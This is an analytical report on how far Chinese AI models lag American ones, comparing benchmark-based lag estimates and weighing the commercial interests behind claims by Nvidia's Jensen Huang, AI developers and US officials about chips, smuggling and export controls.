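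Other estimates for DeepSeek V4 fall between these or close to them. From scores on the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated a lag of only 2.2 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking skills and placed the model between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out in August and November 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its broader finding that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private.)

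The estimates probably vary partly because some tests are public and others are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public test questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lags on private tests are more believable. But private tests may also differ in other ways, such as having harder tasks.

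#### Votes on Arena

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". Stanford HAI, a university institute, based this on Arena scores, which work much like chess ratings. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,400 and the best American model 1,405. By March 2026, the best American model, Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from the Dola-Seed series, scored 1,464, a gap of 39 points, which the institute also expresses as 2.7%.

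If Arena's scores follow the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 56% of the votes between the two. Most people choosing between single answers would hardly notice the difference, so the finding is fair for everyday conversation. It is weaker evidence about long or difficult tasks, where voters may not be able to tell which answer is right. The gap had also grown from 5 points in February 2025 to 39.

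Chinese state media also used a percentage of this kind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had narrowed to around 3%, "the lowest on record". By Arena scores, 3% would not be the lowest, since the gap was 0.4% in February 2025.

#### Kimi K3 from third to ninth

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Moonshot's own tests had also placed the model near the top but not at it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

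Kimi K3's fall to ninth had at least two possible causes. Competitors released new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis added on September 3. Artificial Analysis also revised the index on September 4 and 7, replacing one test and upgrading another in the later revision, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. But the fall had begun by September 1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places on that date, so Kimi K3 was fifth at best.

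On the same day, Mozilla put the best open-weight model two points behind Fable 5. A model's rank depends on how many models are ahead of it, several of which may come from one company, so its rank can fall quickly while its distance from a given rival barely changes. "Third in the world" made China sound closer than the scores justified, and "ninth" made it sound further away.

The gap was wider for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of attacking the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The institutes ran only a few tests and did not give the lag in months. They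 also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what those models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

#### Open-weight models in late 2026

Raschka avoided the problem of changing tests by using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

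This method can slightly overstate a developer's lag, because some companies sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in mid-July but planned to publish the weights on July 27. The method also ignores Chinese models whose weights stay private, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so China's lag could be shorter than that of its best open-weight model.

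The table lists the measurements by date. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2025 and 2026 were Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for China's lag.

| Date | What was compared with the frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
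| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI, quoted by Clark |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Best Chinese models | 6.7 months (current lag) | Calculated above from Epoch AI scores |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
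| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Mid-2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, quoted by Clark |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Raschka |
| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 months (current lag) | Raschka |

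Rows from different sources are not strictly comparable, so the table is a poor guide to small changes, but it can rule out some claims. None of these measurements shows China level with the United States, ahead of it, or years behind. The largest lag Epoch AI measured from 2023 on was 14 months, so the experts who in 2022 gave America a lead of three years or more were too confident, at least about that period. DeepSeek's model before R1 was already less than ten months behind, which contradicts the claim that R1 cut the American lead from years to months. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in July 2026, when commentators wrote that the lead was down to weeks.

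A lag in chips can be much larger than the lag in models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 16 times as large, yet GPT-5 scored only 5 points higher. Chinese developers have made up for scarce compute with more efficient methods and, if the American accusations are right, with distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "large and growing deficit" in Chinese computing power, which developers try to get around by smuggling chips and using hardware abroad. The shortage still matters because a company needs chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train its best model. Brookings lists access to compute among the main constraints on Chinese start-ups.

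### Two forecasts

In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend in the Artificial Analysis index to the day when the gap between open-weight and closed models would reach zero. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, also looked at 18 separate benchmarks and found a steady lag of just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a current lag of 93 days. The five-month estimate was closer to this than the forecast of zero, though somewhat too high.

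A forecast in the opposite direction circulated in late November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published on the technology site Tom's Hardware, had a headline stating that Chinese models may fall "up to nine months" behind. It is unclear who made that estimate, because the headline does not attribute it to anyone.

The news had come out a day earlier. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Z.AI had missed a November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new export rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it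 lost its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) added DeepSeek to the companies with stalled models.

These delays affect particular companies' schedules and don't measure the gap between the two countries. Adding Moonshot's possible six-month delay to a current lag of about three months would give nine months, but that is only a guess about where the number came from. Some measured lags have been about that long, such as the 9.8 months yaroslavvb calculated for DeepSeek V3 and the eight months CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4. Those figures described released models and were not predictions.

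The forecast is still plausible. If Chinese companies release nothing better, their current lag will grow to nine months by early June 2027. An honest restatement would be: "If Chinese companies lose access to overseas computing power, their best public model will be nine months behind the best public American one at some point in 2027." The delays are some evidence for this, but the best Chinese open-weight model was only 64 days behind in early November, so any slowdown had not yet shown up in that measure.

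### What the tests miss

Companies can train models specifically to do well on tests. Test questions may also end up in a model's training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Stanford HAI describes both problems, which are not unique to China. In 2025 critics accused the American company Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis suggesting that companies can raise their Arena scores by adapting models to the platform, without making them more capable in general. Some tests also contain many invalid questions, with the share ranging from 2% to 42% in a review of nine widely used benchmarks.

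An easy test also can't measure how much better one model might be than another once both score in the high nineties, as DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 did in mathematics. Testers then have to switch to harder tasks, which makes it hard to compare results from different years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by setting the best result of each period to 100 and scoring the other models against it. This shows how close the other models were to the leader in a given period, but not how much the leader had improved since the previous period.

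Nearly all the measurements leave out models that companies keep in-house. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores earlier with private models. The true lag is larger than the table suggests if American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if the reverse is true. Public tests cannot show which companies wait longer. Leaving out private models matters most for claims about AGI, since the first company to build it might not release it.

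A ranking by ability also leaves out cost, which affects which models people adopt. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost of a typical task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.99 for the much more capable GPT-5.5. The Chinese cost advantage was small nearer the frontier. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored higher. The claim that Chinese models are cheaper, like any other gap claim, therefore needs to specify which models are being compared and on which task.

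The testers have ties of their own. Artificial Analysis ranks Google's models and launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and Clark, who passed on the British figures, co-founded Anthropic. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so a finding that China is behind could serve as evidence that the controls work. When CAISI announced its first DeepSeek tests in 2025, it stressed the models' "shortcomings and risks" and reported that DeepSeek was behind on performance, cost, security and adoption.

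The center's later work gives some reason to trust it anyway. In 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, a finding that an agency bent on belittling Chinese models would be reluctant to publish. One of CAISI's nine benchmarks came from OpenAI, a possible source of bias, but DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on it by 74% to 72%. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is still the longest for that model, and a reader who distrusts the center can compare it with UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap for open-weight models at hacking. UK AISI works with CAISI but does not answer to the Commerce Department.

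## Judging what chip sellers say

US export rules limit which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made some of the most widely quoted claims about the AI gap. In 2025 and 2026 he said that the United States was well ahead, that China was going to win, and that China had all the chips it needed. His advice that Washington should let American companies sell more in China changed much less.

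### What Nvidia and AMD could gain

Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, according to its annual reports, even though the first export controls arrived in between. (Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024.)

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of all revenue | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
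| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | None yet |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | First chip controls, October 2022 |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | Wider controls, October 2023 |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | No major change in force |

Nvidia's revenue from China dipped after the first controls, partly because sales of video game chips slumped, and then climbed to a record. The company had designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the AI boom raised demand for them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue still halved, because sales elsewhere grew faster.

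The rule that seriously hurt Nvidia came in April 2025, when the US government began to require a license for the H20, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplies it could no longer use, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. In August the government agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue, but H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

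Huang says $50 billion was at stake, which is the size of China's AI market according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He called that market "effectively closed to US industry" on an earnings call in 2025. Nvidia would not have won all of it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. At that share, $50 billion of demand would bring Nvidia about $27 billion a year, or a fifth of its revenue in fiscal 2025.

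AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, is a useful comparison. It earned $6.2 billion in China in 2024, about a quarter of its revenue, but mostly from other products, such as processors for personal computers. The April 2025 rule also covered AMD's MI308 chip. The company took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose about $1.5 billion in sales that year, much less than Nvidia. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, still made a similar but milder argument than Huang's to a Senate committee in May 2025, warning that countries without access to American chips would adopt rival technology, which would then improve with use. Huang is therefore not alone in making this argument, but AMD would also gain from looser rules, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

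Huang has pressed his case in person. On December 3, 2025, he met separately with President Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Five days later Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Brown reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that one senator was not persuaded and said Huang was the wrong person to ask for "objective advice" on whether to sell to China.

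### What Huang said and which rule was in dispute

The table sets Huang's main statements beside the decision that was open at the time.

| Date | Statement | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | China is "right behind" in AI models | The new license requirement for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Export controls were a "failure" | The H20 requirement, and what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Late October 2025 | The United States is "well ahead today" but could lose | The ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China |
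| November 5, 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | The same ban, and state laws on AI |
| Later that day | China is "nanoseconds behind America" | The same |
| May 2026 | China has "all the chips they need" | Sales of the H200, which Washington now allowed under license |
| December 2026 | The United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" | The November rule on overseas data centers, and further limits before Congress |

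The AI Diffusion Rule was a Biden administration plan to license advanced chips worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left open what would come next. So Huang was calling the controls a failure while the government was rewriting them.

His evidence was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to about 50% in four years. That measures harm to Nvidia. Restricting China's access to high-end chips should reduce American sales of them. The policy would have failed if Chinese companies had replaced the missing chips with equally good ones, or if the restrictions had made no difference to what they could build. The evidence on models is mixed. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but with far less compute.

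Huang's statements in late 2025 are the clearest case of a claim that changed more than the evidence did. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, he told a conference in Washington that the United States was well ahead, and about a week later told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a country can lead and still lose, as he had said in Washington. But no new measurement of AI models explains the change of emphasis. Between the two statements, Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and left the ban on the most advanced chips in place.

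Huang may not have been thinking about export rules, though. Axios connected the remark to his frustration with regulation. He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidizing energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. Both complaints concern Nvidia's sales, because regulation can slow its customers at home and the subsidies favor its competitors abroad. The remark still fits his commercial interests, but not the one that a reader who knew only about export controls would suspect.

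Later that day Huang issued the correction about nanoseconds. Even if the unit isn't taken literally, it implies a tie, and there wasn't one. Kimi K2 Thinking came out the next day, and by Epoch AI's scores it left China 204 days behind. "Well ahead today", which Huang had just abandoned, was the most accurate of his three descriptions. "China is going to win" has no date and doesn't define winning, so it can't be proved wrong.

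### The change on smuggling

For years Huang assured the public that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips into China. In May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he also said he was certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

These assurances helped Nvidia, because proof of smuggling is an argument for stricter controls and may expose a seller to penalties. They also fit poorly with Huang's claim that the controls had failed, since he did not cite smuggling, which would have been some of the best available evidence for that failure.

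Others had found evidence of smuggling by then. The think tank CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of which never left the United States.

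Huang declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). He had less choice by December, because Nvidia's board had reinstated him on November 23 and Congress wanted to know how restricted chips had reached China and whether his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation, had put national security at risk. House members questioned him behind closed doors for about 12 hours on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public on December 3.

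At the Senate hearing, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of something he had long denied. The admission went against his interests, since Congress was considering tighter controls. But by December 2026 a denial would have been very hard to defend, so admitting it took less candor than it would have a year earlier.

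He conceded much less about Megaspeed, and he worded his statements carefully. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) quotes what he wrote for the House on December 1: "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. The first statement is a qualified claim about what Megaspeed did, but the second is only about what Huang believed, so it could be true even if Megaspeed had shipped thousands of chips to China. He likewise says only that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer that Nvidia believed was diverting them.

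The dates make the earlier assurances harder to defend. NPR reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. He still said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list the following month. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look at "some of the boxes" in its data centers. He replied "It was not a lie" when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled the public.

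Huang may have believed what he said, since an investigation is not proof. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is investigating too. But finding no evidence of smuggling is more reassuring if the seller looked hard for it. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall".

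Huang also told senators that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly until recently. That is hard to reconcile with his repeated public arguments over the previous year and a half about how chip sales would affect the balance between the two countries.

The senators questioning Huang also made claims about the gap, but did not support them. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opened by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators gain standing by being tough on China, and a hearing about smuggling gave them a good opportunity to do so.

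### How many restricted chips are in China

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say the firm's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure is in gigawatts because the industry measures data centers by electrical power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would run a little over a million of them. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the total computing capacity could be greater than that of a million H100s.

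The public part of the argument starts with trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Nanos and colleagues explain most of the mechanism themselves. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The ratio shows that many servers reach China through other countries, which is often legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict.

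Prices are better evidence. Servers entering China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about the price of one with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. Some of these servers could have contained chips that the US government had licensed, although the Chinese government was restricting those imports.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show $11 billion or more of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.3 gigawatts. The public figures for 2026 could account for about a fifth of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, from routes that the statistics miss, or from private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The company gains customers if people believe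 that official figures miss a great deal. Its evidence makes large-scale diversion likely, but outsiders cannot confirm the 1.5 gigawatts.

If the figure is even roughly right, it complicates both sides' claims. The controls have leaked badly, as their critics say. But Chinese developers went to great trouble and expense to get American chips, which suggests that Chinese chips were not good enough or were in short supply.

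### The argument that controls strengthen Huawei

Huang's main argument applies whichever country is ahead today. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, he argues, and if American law rules out Nvidia and AMD, they will turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei would then have a very large market with no strong foreign competitor. Its profits would pay for research, and the factories that make its chips would learn to make them better and more cheaply as production grew. According to Curi, Huang warned in his statement to the House that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei reach this scale and spread Chinese influence over technology.

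Software could make the effect last, because developers tend to stay with the platform they know. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which does not run on Huawei's chips, and moving a large project to another platform is slow and expensive. Huang said in August 2025 that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China. If they switch to Huawei's platform, they will fix its faults and build tools for it. Chinese open-weight models, which companies around the world already use, might then run best on Huawei's chips, giving those companies a reason to buy the chips. A rule meant to keep American chips out of China could therefore lead American suppliers to lose customers elsewhere, and Washington to lose whatever influence it gets from supplying them.

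Huang told the Senate that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He wants China to buy good American chips that are somewhat behind the best, so that it keeps depending on them. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this approach to a drug dealer hoping to "hook" a customer.

Governments have often helped young industries by keeping foreign competitors out, and an American ban could presumably have a similar effect. Analysts who spoke to Kok and colleagues expected the latest restrictions to make China's push for self-reliance more urgent, as Huang had predicted.

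### What the evidence says about Huawei

The argument assumes that the American government keeps Nvidia out of China, but in 2026 the Chinese government was responsible for much of Nvidia's exclusion. It urged companies to use domestic chips and restricted purchases of the H200 after Washington had licensed them. By early November it was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. Huawei can therefore have a protected market whatever Washington decides. A plan to keep China dependent on American chips also needs the cooperation of the Chinese government, which can see the plan's purpose.

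Nvidia later voluntarily stopped shipping the H200 to China, in the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return. That decision probably cost it little because so many of the chips were already stuck in Hong Kong.

Huawei's immediate problem is making enough chips for the customers it has, but the argument also depends on Huawei needing more customers to grow. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of US export controls and so had a reason to show that they were working, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg gave higher figures that September, reporting that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Even if Huawei carried out that plan, a year's production would only equal the number of H200s in the one shipment held up in Hong Kong, and the H200 is the more powerful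 chip.

SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer on which Huawei relies, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, according to an analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, who also said that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC makes many other products, so the capacity figure is only indirect evidence about AI chips, but the waiting times also suggest that they are in short supply. When a factory is full, another order mostly lengthens the queue. It can also raise prices and encourage the owner to build more factories, which gives Huang's argument some force. But building them takes years, and separate American controls on chipmaking equipment slow it further.

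#### Whether China has all the chips it needs

A testable version of the May 2026 claim is that a shortage of advanced chips was not holding back Chinese AI companies at that time. The November 2026 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, came close to testing this. Wang estimates that such data centers supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If those companies already had more computing power than they needed, losing some of it should not have troubled them much.

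The rule sets a low limit for "significant" compute, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, while developers train frontier models on many thousands. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one network across several sites. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

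Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China", and the company said a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Executives like to blame outside events for delays, but telling investors to expect slower progress hurts their companies, so these statements are partly against interest.

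They describe a loss in November, but Huang was speaking in May. There is less evidence from earlier, and it agrees with them. Reuters reported on November 12, before the government announced the rule, that Chinese companies were scrambling for computing capacity overseas. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected the amount they could use there to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Companies wouldn't wait a year for more chips or rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad if they already had all the chips they needed.

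Huang's claim may be true if it covers only the Chinese military, which can probably meet its needs with far fewer advanced chips than Tencent or Alibaba uses. Huang told senators that Nvidia considered the Chinese military unlikely to depend on American technology. But the military's needs have little bearing on which country will build the best models. If the claim covers all of China's AI industry, it conflicts with Huang's own estimate of the market, because a country with enough chips would be unlikely to offer foreign sellers $50 billion a year.

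Huang's forecast about Huawei is harder to dismiss than his claim about supply. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes the sales and competes with Chinese developers, expects China to build its own chip industry. He wrote in January 2026 that this would take many years and that American chips would give China "a big boost during that time". Huang and Amodei disagree mainly about timing. If Chinese factories remain the bottleneck, selling American chips adds to China's compute now and does little to slow Huawei. Huang's argument would be stronger if SMIC's capacity grew quickly, or if Huawei began to win large orders outside China.

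## Judging what AI developers say

American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies they warn about, so they have an obvious interest in US policy on Chinese AI. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all advised the White House on AI policy. They broadly agreed that the United States had to work to stay ahead, but they asked for different policies, most of which suited the business of the company asking. Independent tests support their descriptions of the gap fairly well, but there is much less support for their forecasts of what would happen without the policies they wanted.

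### What developers could gain

Export controls limit how much compute a developer's Chinese competitors can get, and may also leave more chips for American buyers. Limits on distillation make it harder for those competitors to copy what the developer spent heavily to build.

Open-weight models threaten the prices that companies can charge for closed ones. Any cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, costs far less per task than the more capable GPT-5.5, and many customers don't need the best model. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain if the government restricted Chinese open-weight models, or if customers came to think of them as dangerous. Microsoft is in a different position because it also rents out computing power, which customers can use to run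 other companies' models.

Developers can also gain by making the gap look wide, because customers and investors like to back a leader. In its advice to the White House, Anthropic (2025) urged the government to protect the American lead from China and described its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet as, by many benchmarks, the most capable AI system on the market. Which way a developer's claims lean therefore depends on its audience and what it is asking for, and can't be predicted just from knowing that it has a stake.

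### How witnesses used China in the Senate

Most witnesses at the Senate's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 came from the technology industry. Leach sorted their testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building it. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

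Witnesses and senators used China in two different arguments. Senator Coons and Nvidia's William Dally, quoted earlier, were concerned with competition between American and Chinese technology. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia, accepted that "something needs to be done" about AI but warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation, which he contrasted with a market-driven American tradition. The two arguments are independent, but both are useful to a company that wants light regulation.

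In the passages Leach quotes on this theme, no one says how far ahead either country was, so there is no estimate to check against test results. Her study is good evidence of how people talked about China at the hearings. But because she chose representative passages and did not count them, it can't show how often people talked this way or whether industry witnesses did so more than senators.

### The submissions on the AI Action Plan

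Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote his company's reply, and Google published its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's submission, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarizes Meta's and Microsoft's. Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) is a useful comparison of the companies' positions.

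*Fair use* is the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. *Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. In the table, a dash means that a request was not one of the company's main ones.

| Company | On China or the American lead | State laws | Copyright and data | Power supply | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The lead is "not wide and is narrowing" | Preempt those on frontier models | Protect training as fair use | Faster permits, tax credits and loans | Keep them strict for China, loosen them for more friendly countries |
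| Anthropic | Controls can "widen" the lead | – | – | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Tighten them and add the H20 |
| Google | The lead is "not assured" | Preempt those on frontier models | Keep fair use and similar exceptions | Faster permits and new transmission lines | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less |
| Meta | Open models are "essential" to beat China | Avoid a patchwork | Declare training fair use by executive order | – | None on open models |
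| Microsoft | America must stay at the forefront | – | Open up publicly funded data | Modernize the grid, permit data centers | Loosen them for more countries, enforce them better |

(Microsoft's position on chips comes from a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, that Meyer describes.)

OpenAI described the gap reasonably, since the independent estimates put DeepSeek's R1 closer to the frontier than V3 had been a month earlier. Lehane didn't exaggerate R1 either, and called its reasoning "at best on par with several US models". Google said only that the lead was not assured, which is too weak a claim to be wrong.

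#### State laws and copyright

Lehane listed four strategic advantages that China had over the United States. Two were the Chinese government's power to marshal resources quickly and its influence over countries that need its infrastructure money. The other two were burdens that American companies faced at home or in allied countries from state AI laws and copyright rules, which OpenAI wanted changed.

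Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is plausible for open-weight models, because a state can do little to a company in Beijing whose model people have already downloaded. But he did not estimate how much the laws would slow American developers, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether they threaten the American lead. The 781 state bills he cited were proposals, not laws in force.

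The argument had supporters in Congress, where the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025. Proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the measure did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that such measures would not keep the United States ahead, because AI capabilities spread so quickly that any lead gained by deregulating would disappear within months. The measured lags support the claim that capabilities spread quickly. But a lead of a few months could still be valuable if something decisive happened during it, which is what Anthropic's chief executive believes.

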